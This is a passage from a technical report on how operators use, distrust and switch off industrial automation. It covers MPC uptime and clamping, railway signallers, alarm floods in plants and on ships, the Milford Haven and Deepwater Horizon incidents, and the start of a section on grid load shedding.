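Later figures are mostly lower. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights into control loop*, reports on 116 plants that used monitoring software from his company, Control Station. In these plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were occasionally outside it. Nash compares this with David Ender's 1993 estimate that more than 30% were in manual, and concludes that plants have improved considerably.

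The change from Desborough and Miller's figure is probably real, but differences in definition exaggerate it. Nash counts departures from the mode that engineers have set as normal, so a start-up controller that is meant to be in manual would not count. A loop in manual 40% of the time would be open loop for Desborough and Miller but would not be in Nash's 14%. Plants that pay for monitoring software may also maintain their loops better than other plants do.

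In 2016, *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* still gave the older estimate, repeating a statement by Starr that a typical plant runs 30% of its loops in manual. The share can be higher at individual plants: Chemical Engineering's *Why Control Loop Optimization Is More Important Than Ever* describes one where the first monitoring reports showed more than 40% of loops in manual.

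A high share of control loops in automatic can also be misleading. In *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, Kano and Ogawa describe a monomer plant where 90% of the 190 loops were in automatic over 30 days. The operators had tuned the loops to respond very weakly, so disturbances easily upset the process and the operators often had to adjust it by hand. Engineers retuned 112 of the loops in 12 days, which reduced the standard deviation of the controlled quantities by an average of 37%.

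### Uptime of model predictive control

When operators switch off model predictive control (MPC), they lose the coordination of a whole unit, whereas putting a single loop in manual means taking over only one valve. Desborough and Miller estimated that as many as 30% of MPC applications were inoperative and that operators had clamped a similar number so tightly that they were effectively off. If both estimates were right, only about 40% were working as intended. Unlike the figure for single loops, these estimates come without a described sample, and "as many as" makes them upper bounds.

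Reported uptimes from the same period look better. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), by David Shook of the monitoring company Matrikon, cites an average of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants, both taken from an article published in 2002. At those rates, the controller would be off for about 51 and 84 days a year, respectively.

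Both averages are too high for Desborough and Miller's upper bound to apply to those plants, because average uptime would be at most 70% if 30% of controllers were permanently off. The surveys may have left out controllers that plants had already abandoned. Shell and the ethylene producers may also have had more engineers to maintain their controllers than most companies.

Shook himself is much more pessimistic about MPC, writing that 25% of applications fail within months of commissioning, another 40% fail within about three years, 25% survive with reduced benefits and only 10% improve. He cites no data for these percentages, and he says that online monitoring, which his company sold, distinguishes the successful 10%. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with an average uptime of 77% or more unless many "failed" controllers were still switched on.

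More recent sources give targets and impressions rather than new averages. In AFPM's *Question 49*, the record of a 2017 discussion organised by the American refiners' trade association, Jeremy Theiss of Marathon Petroleum says the company's target is more than 90%. Marathon adjusts that measure for how effectively the controller works, because a controller can be on and achieve very little.

### How uptime hides clamping

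Suppose two MPC applications can each adjust ten flows. In a 720-hour month, the first is on 90% of the time, but operators have set the upper and lower limits of seven flows so close together that those flows can barely move. The second is on only 60% of the time, with all ten flows free to move. Multiplying the hours each controller was on by its number of free flows gives a rough measure of how much freedom it had.

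| | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 90% | 60% |
| Hours on | 648 | 432 |
| Flows free to move | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Free flow-hours, out of 7,200 | 1,944 | 4,320 |
| Share of possible freedom | 27% | 60% |

A manager who compares uptimes will send an engineer to the second controller, although the first has less than half as much freedom. This measure of freedom still treats all flows as equally important. The first controller may be worth having if the three free flows are the ones that earn the money, but otherwise it may be worth almost nothing.

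Engineers can collect more detail than the uptime figure gives. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) notes that individual variables may be out of service while the controller as a whole is active. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a conference abstract, recommends monitoring both the master switch and each variable that the controller can move. Engineers also need to check the limits, because a variable can be in service and still be clamped by them.

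The width of the permitted range is more informative than how often a flow sits at one of its limits, because an optimiser that is working properly is designed to push the process against limits. If engineers consider any reflux between 20 and 40 tonnes an hour acceptable and the operator allows only 29 to 30, the controller has 5% of its intended range.

A narrow range may be a sensible response to a problem elsewhere. Desborough and Miller describe a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. In 1998 the refinery changed its feed and product mix, and the reactor temperatures began to oscillate. The MPC for those temperatures was often fully constrained, and an optimiser meant to maximise the feed could not run safely.

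A specialist found that four ordinary control loops were poorly tuned. The engineers retuned them, updated a few of the MPC's models and changed some temperature limits. The refinery could then switch on the optimiser and increase throughput. It would have been dangerous to tell the operators to widen their limits before fixing the oscillation, because the reactions give off a lot of heat.

### Why operators switch MPC off

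Boder gives the fullest list of reasons for switching MPC off, based on 39 years of work with industrial control and related technology. The table groups the main reasons by whether the operator is switching off a controller that would have performed badly or one that would have performed well. This grouping is the report's interpretation, since Boder treats most of the reasons as problems for engineers to solve.

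| Reason | Justified rejection or disuse? |
|---|---|
| A limit that matters to operators is missing from the controller | Justified if the controller is about to cross that limit |
| The model is wrong or out of date | Justified once the operator can control the process better |
| Nobody trained the shift | Understandable, but disuse if the controller was working |
| The controller is too large for the operator to isolate a fault | Justified for the faulty part, disuse of the rest |
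| The controller does not make the work easier | Disuse if it still benefits the plant |
| The operator prefers to run the unit by hand | Usually disuse |

Boder says that operators on an untrained shift have a legitimate reason to switch the controller off. But a reasonable decision doesn't always give the better result, because an operator who has never seen the controller may switch off a good one or a bad one for the same reason. Training would prevent operators from switching off a good controller, but a bad one needs an engineer to fix it.

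A preference for manual control may also benefit the plant. Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift to keep their skills. An operator who does so because they enjoy it gets the same practice, though nobody has planned when or for how long.

Large controllers also make it harder for operators to isolate a fault. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues point out in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that when an operator removes one variable, the controller recalculates what to do with all the others. It may then move several flows in ways the operator did not expect. Those moves may be correct, but an operator who has just removed a suspect temperature and sees four flows change has good reason to think the fault is still there. Splitting the MPC into smaller controllers makes such effects easier to predict and lets operators switch off one while the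 others keep running.

Forbes and colleagues come closest to describing a direct response to surprise. They warn that an operator who switches MPC off after a puzzling move may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Other operators, they write, leave everything to MPC and then blame it for every problem in the process. The coauthors who worked at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 of these controllers, report from experience that plants used MPC clearly more where operators had attended basic training and talked regularly with engineers. They give no figures, and a plant that trains its operators well probably also maintains its controllers well, which could also explain the higher use.

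*Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* describes cases in which plants unfairly blamed advanced control for an incident and switched it off. The engineers responsible for the controls were busy elsewhere, and eventually nobody remembered that the plant had them. The abstract gives no names or numbers, and it uses these cases to argue for remote monitoring.

Switching off a suspect controller during an investigation can be prudent even if the controller turns out to be working properly. Disuse begins when the investigation clears the controller but nobody switches it back on. A bad reputation can make that more likely. In *Making APC Work*, Dhaliwal reports often hearing that "operators can do a better job" and finds such opinions hard to change once they have spread through a company.

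Almost none of this evidence comes directly from operators. Boder, Dhaliwal and Shook work for companies that supply or support advanced control. Desborough and Miller draw on research for which Honeywell interviewed more than twenty managers, control engineers and instrument technicians at eight sites, but its list of interviewees does not include operators. Eric Légaré of the refiner Andeavor told the AFPM meeting that operators say "I do not trust it" and never turn the controller on, but this is an engineer's account of what operators say.

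### What rail signallers do

For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched British railway signallers at work and asked them about Automated Route Setting (ARS), the system they supervised. ARS sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train should go first when some are late. Signallers can switch it off completely, disable it on one section of track, or set a route themselves before it does.

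The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6:00 pm, and the observer noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Three signallers happened to be on duty twice, which made 24 observations.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
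| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Not signalling | 22% | 4% | 66% |

Only one signaller chose to work without ARS, so a log of whether it was on would have shown nearly identical behaviour in 23 of the 24 observations. Yet some signallers intervened many times as much as others. Most of this variation seemed to come from the individual, because signallers at the same workstation dealt with almost the same trains. But lasting differences between people cannot explain all of it. One man was observed twice at the same workstation, on two days when it was reportedly running smoothly, and he intervened very differently each time.

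Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS. The researchers grouped the signallers by how much each intervened compared with others at the same workstation, then compared the ratings of the eight who intervened least with those of the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable.

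Ratings of the system's competence did not differ clearly between the groups. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence or reliability for real safety-critical automation, contrary to laboratory findings. Another explanation is that the signallers largely agreed about competence: they all thought ARS performed well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. A shared opinion cannot explain why some signallers intervene more than others, even if it strongly affects how all of them work.

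The comparison is also weak because it involves only 13 people. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour, making 57 comparisons. About three of these would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and nine did. However, people who rate one statement highly tend to rate similar ones highly too, so the nine results are not nine separate pieces of evidence. It is also unclear whether understanding ARS leads signallers to leave it alone, or whether leaving it alone helps them learn what it does.

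Most of the signallers considered ARS less competent than themselves but still left it on. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would predict that they would choose manual control. But unlike operators of the pasteurisation plant, the signallers could let ARS set most of the routes and take over the few they were worried about. Interventions with the trackerball lasted eight seconds on average.

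Balfe and colleagues describe these interventions as disuse, but they did not check what ARS would have done, so some may have prevented a poor decision. The observations also did not record why the signallers intervened, and they may not have been responding to surprises. ARS does not indicate which route it will set, so signallers rely on experience to decide when to step in, and they can do so before it acts.

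Like process operators, the signallers were experienced professionals who supervised reliable automation and were responsible for the result. Their behaviour makes it plausible that process operators also intervene in part of the automation much more often than they switch off all of it, and that those who understand it intervene less. The signallers' numbers cannot be applied to a plant, though, because a signaller decides about one train at a time and usually sees the result within minutes, while an MPC adjusts many flows every minute and the column may take an hour to settle. A clamp also stays in place, whereas a route no longer matters once the train has passed.

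### Free limits or an on-off switch

Of Boder's two policies, leaving the limits free gives operators that intermediate choice, because they can deal with one faulty flow and keep the rest of the MPC running. Locking most of the limits prevents most clamping, but a single bad flow may then force the operator to switch off the whole controller.

The choice between the two policies depends on how soon someone notices a clamped flow, as an invented example shows. One of ten flows develops a fault at six on a Friday evening, and an engineer can repair it at nine on Monday morning. Under the restrictive policy, the operator switches the MPC off, and the plant loses MPC control of all ten flows for 63 hours, or 630 flow-hours. Under the permissive policy, the operator clamps the faulty flow. The plant loses 63 flow-hours if the engineer finds the clamp on Monday. If nobody notices it, the loss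 passes 630 flow-hours after just over 26 days and keeps growing.

The restrictive policy therefore suits a plant where staff forget about clamps but respond quickly when a controller is off, and works badly where nobody responds at all. Dhaliwal finds that engineers responsible for advanced control often spend only 15% to 20% of their time on it. At such a plant, staff under this policy could leave controllers off instead of clamped, although this would at least show up in the uptime figures.

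It also puts more pressure on operators at night, when they have fewer colleagues to ask. An operator who distrusts one move but cannot narrow a limit must either accept the move or run the whole unit by hand. A plant could avoid both problems by letting operators clamp a flow for a limited time, after which the system prompts them to renew or remove the limit. The international standard for safety systems already requires a time limit for bypasses. Boder does not discuss this option, and neither of the policies he describes has been tested in a controlled comparison.

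### What logs leave out

Desborough and Miller describe a typical sequence of events to show why a log is difficult to read. A night-shift operator changes a controller's tuning to push production while the cooling water is cold. The day-shift operator, who does not know about the change, is trying to save energy and gets repeated alarms from the same controller. The day-shift operator puts the controller in manual, loses some of the energy saving and has to keep adjusting the process by hand for the rest of the shift.

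A log of control modes would show only that the controller spent several hours in manual. The control system's event log would add the tuning change, the alarms and the moment of the switch, and an engineer could work out much of what happened from their order. Neither log would show that nobody had told the day-shift operator about the change, or whether that operator thought the controller was broken, dangerous or merely annoying. Nash reports that operators often say they feel safer when they are in control. A switch to manual made for that reason would look the same in a log as one made because the operator had good reason to suspect a faulty sensor.

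Average uptime is even less useful for working out why a controller was off. A controller with 86% uptime is off for about 24 hours a week. That could be the result of four surprises that each led an operator to switch it off for the last six hours of a shift, or of a single instrument failure that took a day to repair.

Engineers could look for signs that MPC moves surprise operators by comparing how often operators select manual in the ten minutes after a large or unusual move with how often they do so in other ten-minute periods. None of these surveys includes such a count. Even a clearly higher rate after these moves would not prove that surprise was the cause, because an MPC makes its largest moves during upsets, when operators have other good reasons to take over. A short on-screen question each time an operator selects manual would help to distinguish surprise from these other reasons,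 provided that operators had time to answer and did not expect managers to use the answers against them.

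## Alarm overload: plant logs and experiments

Operators often learn of an abnormal automatic action from an alarm. If the protection system on the distillation column shuts off the steam, temperatures fall, flows drop and pumps stop. Many of these changes set off alarms, even though the trip has worked as intended. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) write in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* that so many alarms may follow a trip on a ship that the crew can hardly see whether something else has failed to trip. Without knowing whether the protection worked, the crew have little basis for deciding whether to step in.

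Alarms can also discourage operators from using automation. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, a column by the alarm consultant David Strobhar, describes an operator who switched on the advanced control of a crude oil unit at the start of a shift. Alarms sounded 230 times in the next five minutes and 290 times in the five minutes after that. The rate peaked half an hour into the event, at 340 in five minutes, and the event destroyed the catalyst on a downstream unit. Such a shift gives an operator a reason to leave advanced control off, and uptime figures would not show that reason.

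### Four problems and their benchmarks

"Too many alarms" can mean four different things, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

| Problem | Typical cause | Effect on the operator | Benchmark for one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average rate | Alarms on conditions that need no action | Less time to watch and adjust the process | About one alarm in ten minutes, and at most about two |
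| Alarm flood | One upset pushes many readings past their limits | The original fault is hard to find | No more than ten alarms in any ten minutes |
| Standing alarms | Equipment is out of service, or the plant runs beyond its alarm limits | Old alarms clutter the screens and mask new ones | Fewer than five long-standing alarms on any day |
| Nuisance alarms | A sensor is faulty, or a reading hovers around its limit | The operator learns to disbelieve the alarm | No alarms that switch on and off repeatedly |

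*The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, warns that companies often concentrate on the average alarm rate when floods or standing alarms are the worse problem. An average can hide a flood. A plant with one alarm an hour and a single weekly burst of 1,000 would average 167 a day, only slightly above the target of 144 a day, or one every ten minutes.

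These benchmarks come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the 2014 edition of the international standard IEC 62682, which built on it. The international standard also recommends that the ten most frequent alarms make up no more than 5% of the total. ISA revised its standard in 2016, and the IEC revised its own in 2022. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, popularised the benchmark of one alarm every ten minutes on average. Its fourth edition came out in 2024.

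The numbers are practical targets based on surveys and engineers' experience. An important early survey, by M. L. Bransby for the British safety regulator in the late 1990s, covered 96 control-room operators at 15 sites. No experiment has found that operators suddenly fail above ten alarms in ten minutes. That rate allows a minute per alarm, which seems reasonable for an operator who has to read it, find the cause and act. A difficult fault can take far longer, while ten alarms with the same obvious cause can take less than ten minutes in total.

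### When most alarms are false

Parasuraman and Riley's point about rare dangers also holds for an alarm that occasionally misses one. Suppose again that a hazard is present at one check in 1,000 and that 1% of safe checks produce a false alarm, but that the alarm detects only 99% of hazards. In 100,000 checks it will detect 99 of the 100 hazards and give 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

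99 / (99 + 999) = 9%

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the alarm will then miss more hazards. The table assumes the readings follow bell curves of equal width, one centred on the normal value and one on the hazardous value.

| Threshold | Hazards detected | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
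| Lower | 99.9% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2% | 0 |
| Original | 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
| Higher | 94% | 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% | 6 |
| Highest | 82% | 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% | 18 |

The highest threshold would make the alarm much easier to believe, but it would miss 18 hazards in every 100,000 checks instead of one. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a product-quality alarm but dangerous for an explosive-gas alarm.

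At the original threshold, an operator answers about 11 alarms for every real hazard. If each answer takes ten minutes, the operator spends nearly two hours to find one real hazard. Ignoring the alarm then makes sense if missing a hazard does less harm than answering about 11 alarms. The operator may also have better uses for those two hours, especially during an upset. This reasoning weighs only one alarm against one operator's time, and it fails when a missed hazard can kill people.

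A second detector makes it much easier to tell real alarms from false ones. If two detectors of this quality make their mistakes independently, both will go off at 98 of the 100 hazards but at only 10 of the 99,900 safe checks, so about 91% of double alarms will be true. The gain is smaller if dust, steam or a power fault can trigger both detectors at once.

### Responding late, silencing and disabling

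An operator who responds late to a doubtful alarm still has the information and can act on it if a second alarm follows. Silencing the alarm stops the noise but normally leaves the message on the screen. Disabling it removes the warning for everyone, including the next shift.

On ships, silencing an alarm can nearly disable it. Schliemann-Haug's group found that watchkeepers on one cruise ship silenced many engine-room alarms without formally accepting them. An alarm left in this state did not sound again if the reading returned to normal and then crossed its limit a second time. Engineers could therefore silence a nuisance alarm and not hear it when a real fault occurred later.

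At the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, the day and night drillers both switched off the entire alarm system before a blowout and fire in 2018. According to *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, the system would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout, which is probably why the drillers disabled it. The report quotes the US Chemical Safety Board's conclusion that most of these alarms would not have warned of the blowout.

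The drillers may therefore have lost little useful warning by switching the system off. But they then had to notice gas entering the well in other ways, and the crew skipped many of the required flow checks, in which workers look for fluid coming out of a well that should be still. Disabling a bad alarm can be reasonable and still leave an operator in danger if nothing replaces it.

### Alarm rates on ships and in plants

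Schliemann-Haug and colleagues measured alarm load in unusual detail. They surveyed 65 watchkeeping officers on 15 ships run by ten companies, and analysed more than 40 million logged machinery events from 11 of the ships. They chose ships with good safety performance, reasoning that problems found there would probably exist on worse ships too.

| Measure | Benchmark | Result on the ships |
|---|---|---|
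| Average machinery alarms per day | About 144 | About 1,850 to 2,500 on three cruise ships; two ferries met the benchmark |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | From 21 on a product tanker to more than 4,600 on a cruise ship |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | 5% | 12% to 90%, with an average of 39% |

The busiest of the three cruise ships reached about 22,500 alarms on its worst day. Some of the alarms had little to do with sailing. On one vessel, the treatment plant for the spa pool produced 97,215 alarms in a year, and an engineer said operators sometimes took turns sitting and muting them.

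The standards assume a control room that is always staffed, but engineers on many ships leave theirs unattended at night and rely on alarms to call them. On five ships built to run this way, the share of nights with at least one alarm between 10 pm and 6 am ranged from 30% to 94%. An average alarm rate that looks acceptable for a staffed control room can still disrupt an engineer's sleep on those ships.

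The officers' answers closely resembled those in Bransby's survey of industrial operators. Officers said 29% of their ten most typical alarms required them to take action, compared with 26% in the earlier survey. During a major fault, 53% of engineers and 39% of bridge officers always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them. A bridge officer on one ship said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." Engineers on the same ship could accept only one alarm at a time, so two of them had to stop other work to clear the list.

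Plant records are consistent with this, though they are less detailed. Guy's (2016) student dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, analysed about three months of alarms from a process plant. The share of high-priority alarms was five to six times what the standards recommend. If so many alarms are high-priority, the priority level gives operators little help in deciding which to answer first.

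Logs can also miss alarms during the heaviest floods. In *Managing Human Reliability*, Bullemer and Reising look back on visits to five process plants in 1993 and 1994 that led to an industry research consortium on abnormal situations. Alarm floods had contributed to operators' failures to detect or understand upsets. The floods also overwhelmed the logging systems, so investigators often lacked the information they needed. Storage has improved since, but Schliemann-Haug's team still found limited alarm memory in the ship data, so the highest recorded peaks may be underestimates.

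### The flood at Milford Haven

An electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on the morning of 24 July 1994. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant under control. Flammable liquid then escaped from the flare system, which is meant to burn off unwanted gas, and exploded. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times the benchmark rate for an alarm flood.

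HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* names the excessive number of alarms as one reason the operators responded less effectively. It also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The false valve position matters most for understanding how the operators saw the automation. They were trying to explain rising levels and pressures caused by a closed valve that the display showed as open. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think but would not have corrected the display. A screen that compared the flow into each vessel with the flow out could have exposed the contradiction hours before the final flood.

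### Inhibited detectors on Deepwater Horizon

Gas from a well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), gas detectors raised alarms on the bridge and at two other control stations. Someone at one of those stations then had to sound the general alarm by hand to warn the whole crew.

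The crew routinely set a number of detectors to "inhibited", so that gas would show on the control panel but no alarm would sound. They did this to stop false alarms from waking people at night on a rig where people worked in shifts and slept close to the machinery. But an inhibited detector's warning depended on somebody looking at the panel.

PBS's *oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion technician says* gives a broader account, that the fire and gas alarm system had been disabled for a year. The Coast Guard concludes only that a number of detectors "may have been bypassed or inoperable" at the time, which is the safer wording. Both accounts rest on the chief electronics technician's July 2010 testimony to investigators, so the official report is not independent confirmation. The technician was also suing the rig's owner, Transocean.

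Although some gas detectors were inhibited, several gas alarms sounded on the bridge before the explosions, and the crew acknowledged them. The procedure required the officer on watch to sound the general alarm once two or more detectors had gone off. This was a sensible rule because double alarms are much more reliable than single ones. Nobody sounded the general alarm until the explosions. The officer later told investigators, "It was a lot to take in."

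The bridge crew also did not shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas. The detectors did not shut them down automatically, and the officer had not been trained in when to order a shutdown. Stopping the engines would have cut the power that held the rig in position above the well. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks alarms probably overwhelmed the bridge crew. The crew also had no clear instruction for a decision that carried serious risks either way, and this probably mattered as much as the number of alarms.

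The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown on the control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals a well. The shutdown was supposed to cut the panel's power if its air pressure dropped, so that gas entering the panel could not reach a spark. Opening the panel's doors could trigger the shutdown, and the crew wanted to avoid the interruptions. The chief electrician had heard that the bypass was five years old and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". Investigators could not establish whether gas ignited in the panel.

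An audit seven months earlier had found a problem with standing alarms on the fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin. The panel showed so many active faults and overrides that the system there was inoperable, but neither the driller nor the assistant driller on duty knew about them.

### Fatigue, overload or justified distrust

People often attribute such cases to alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after long exposure to alarms that needed no action. Operators may also respond badly because they have more alarms than anyone could handle, or because they have correctly learned that a particular alarm is usually false. Both can happen without operators becoming less sensitive to alarms in general.

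Most of the direct research on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where researchers can film nurses and time their responses to patient monitors. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after more needless alarms in the previous two hours. However, nurses whose monitors sound often may also have more to do, which could explain the delay. A nurse can usually walk to one patient and see whether an alarm is real, whereas a plant operator may have to work out which of several hundred alarms came from the original fault.

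The ship and plant evidence mainly shows overload. Even a well-rested engineer could not read 4,600 alarms in ten minutes. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues argue that every false alarm gradually changes how watchkeepers respond, and the officers' accounts support this, but the study did not time responses to the same alarm before and after long exposure.

The researchers' closest evidence of reduced sensitivity comes from a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. They counted 163 alarms on the bridge in 2 hours and 41 minutes, while the officers estimated 50 to 70. The officers may have stopped noticing most of the alarms, or they may have heard them all and seen no reason to count. Almost all the alarms came from the radar and electronic chart, and on a clear, quiet night the officers were navigating mainly by looking out of the windows.

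The captain of another large cruise ship wrote to the researchers that the bridge team suffered from alarm fatigue, and feared that they would miss an important alarm. The captain also reported that the helmsman could not always hear orders over the alarms, which would have been a problem even for a fully alert crew. Alarms sounded on 12 displays at more than 85 decibels, sometimes every 10 or 15 seconds during an arrival. In the past, covering the speakers with electrical tape had been about the only way to reduce the noise.

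Plants could use their logs to test for alarm fatigue, but they would need to choose carefully which response to time. Guy analysed the time between an alarm and its acknowledgement, which control systems record automatically. During an alarm flood, though, operators may acknowledge alarms quickly just to stop the noise. A better test would measure the time to the first useful action after the same genuine alarm, at the same workload, before and after engineers removed the false alarms. If operators responded faster afterwards, they could have recovered from fatigue or reasonably come to trust the alarms more, and interviews might help to tell which.

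### Fewer alarms or fewer tasks

If overload is the operators' main problem, engineers can reduce the number of alarms or automate some of the work that an upset creates. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) reports an experiment that compared the two approaches. Eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with several months to 30 years of experience, used a detailed simulator of the plant's cold section, which separates the products at low temperatures.

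Each scenario began with a trip of the propylene refrigeration compressor. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and sending excess gas to the flare. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, but the display showed it as closed. The operator had to find this valve while still dealing with the trip.

Operators worked through four combinations of alarm count and manual control in random order. The alarm system produced about 250 alarms, or about five when it suppressed those irrelevant to the plant's current state. Operators made about 120 control moves, or about eight when an automatic program called "safe park" did the rest. After each run they rated their workload, and the simulator recorded how much gas had gone to the flare by the time they identified the faulty valve.

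| Change | Operators' rated workload | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|
| From about 250 alarms to about 5 | Lower | About the same |
| From about 120 moves to about 8 | Lower | Lower |

Removing 98% of the alarms made the upset feel easier without clearly improving the outcome for the plant. Managers who judge an alarm project by operators' opinions or by the number of alarms removed could therefore overestimate its benefit. Automating the moves made the upset feel easier and also improved the outcome. However, operators had known the safe-park program for years, while the reduction to five alarms was new to them, so more practice might have increased the benefit of having fewer alarms.

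The experiment does not establish which approach is better. Each of the four combinations had its own faulty valve, so some of the differences may have come from how hard each valve was to find. With only 11 operators, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the alarms on flaring. The participants also knew in advance that a valve would fail, so they had reason to look for it even when alarms filled the screen. On an ordinary shift, a flood of alarms might make the fault harder to notice than it was in the experiment.

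Flaring is also an indirect measure of detection, because the program can reduce it by isolating the plant faster even if the operator takes just as long to find the valve. The article's closing summary reports reductions of 35% to 70% in response time, workload and flaring, but describes no separate measurement of response time. The comparison does show that reducing the number of alarms is different from controlling an upset better.

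### Removing, suppressing and ordering alarms

Rationalisation is meant to lower the average alarm rate. Engineers and operators review the alarms one by one, keep those that call for an action, and give each a suitable limit and priority. Strobhar estimates that 40% to 50% of alarms on a unit that has never had such a review need no action or duplicate another alarm. Plants resist removing them because operators worry that they will need one someday. Alarms also accumulate. The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island had more than twice as many as its sister reactor.

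A three-month comparison reported by Schliemann-Haug and colleagues suggests that reviewing alarms has a large benefit. It covered two pairs of similar manufacturing units at one site. The newer units had about 40% more measuring and control points, and engineers had reviewed all their alarms. During steady running, they averaged about one alarm in ten minutes, while the older units had up to seven times as many. The older units also had two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, although only the newer units had a plant trip. Newer instruments and control equipment may account for some of the difference.

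Engineers can often start reducing alarm overload by dealing with a few troublesome alarms. During seven days on a cruise ship, one of the researchers and the crew dealt with six of the ten most frequent alarms. Those six had sounded 101,925 times in six months, about 21% of the total. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had sounded about 121,600 times. The repairs should prevent such alarms, but the paper gives no alarm rate for the months afterwards.

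Two of the ten alarms warned about the temperature of the steam plant's hot wells, the tanks that collect condensed water. Someone had fitted two valves incorrectly, so the controllers were pushing the temperature the wrong way, and the alarms sounded so often that they looked like nuisances. Deleting them would have reduced the alarm rate but left the faulty automation running. The researchers therefore recommend repairing the process before changing its alarms.

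Strobhar says that none of the alarm-related events he has examined was caused by a missing alarm, and that excessive alarms have contributed to several multimillion-dollar incidents. His experience is a good argument against keeping every alarm just in case, but it may understate the risk of leaving out a needed alarm. Alarms that were never installed leave no log entries, so an investigator who starts with alarm-related events will mostly find alarms that sounded.

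Suppressing alarms according to the plant's state is meant to reduce alarm floods. When operators deliberately stop a pump, for example, the system can hide the low-flow alarm that follows. IOGP recommends this for drilling, where a reading that is dangerous in one operation may be normal in another. Guy estimated from old logs that targeted suppression, together with repairs and tuning, could cut alarm rates by 30% at the plant he studied. The ethylene experiment is a better test, and in it suppression clearly reduced workload but not flaring.

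Alarm suppression can be dangerous if the system is wrong about the plant's state. In the ethylene scenarios, the display showed an open valve as closed. If the suppression rules had used the same signal, they could have hidden a flow alarm that would have revealed the fault. Engineers can reduce this risk by confirming the state with an independent measurement, such as flow, and by letting operators call up a list of all hidden alarms.

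A first-cause display keeps the alarms but marks the one that came first, which helps operators find where an alarm flood began. None of these studies measured its effect separately. The first alarm also does not always indicate the cause, because a sensitive pressure alarm may sound before a slow temperature alarm on the equipment that failed. AI tools that group alarms by probable cause have the same problem. At Milford Haven, the screen showed the shut valve as open, so the earliest alarm would probably have pointed to an effect of the valve's closure.

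## Load shedding: what grid investigations show

A refinery operator facing a flood of alarms may have minutes or even hours to act. On a power grid, losing one large power station can require action within seconds, so relays automatically disconnect some customers. Investigators reconstruct these events from recorders that time each action to a fraction of a second. Their reports describe what the automation did, what control room operators did before and after, and in some cases why the automation barely acted.

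### How automatic load shedding works

The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe and India. If a power station disconnects, the remaining generators make up the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down.

The inertia constant measures this store of energy. It is the number of seconds for which the machines could deliver their full rated output from rotation alone. Because the energy depends on the square of the speed, a 1% drop in speed uses up about 2% of the store. The frequency therefore falls at

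rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system rating)

If a system rated at 30,000 MVA with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1,000 MW, the rate is

1,000 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30,000) = 0.21 Hz per second

The frequency reaches 49 Hz in about five seconds if nothing else responds. Usually, other generators open their valves, batteries discharge, and motors draw slightly less power as they slow, so the fall often stops by itself.

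Load shedding disconnects customers when other measures fail to stop a fall in grid frequency. Engineers divide customers into blocks and fit relays to the feeders, the lines that supply each district. Each relay measures the frequency and disconnects its feeder when it falls to a preset value. The example below continues the calculation with two invented stages of 600 MW each and no other response.

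| Time | Frequency | Event | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 Hz | A power station disconnects | 1,000 MW short |
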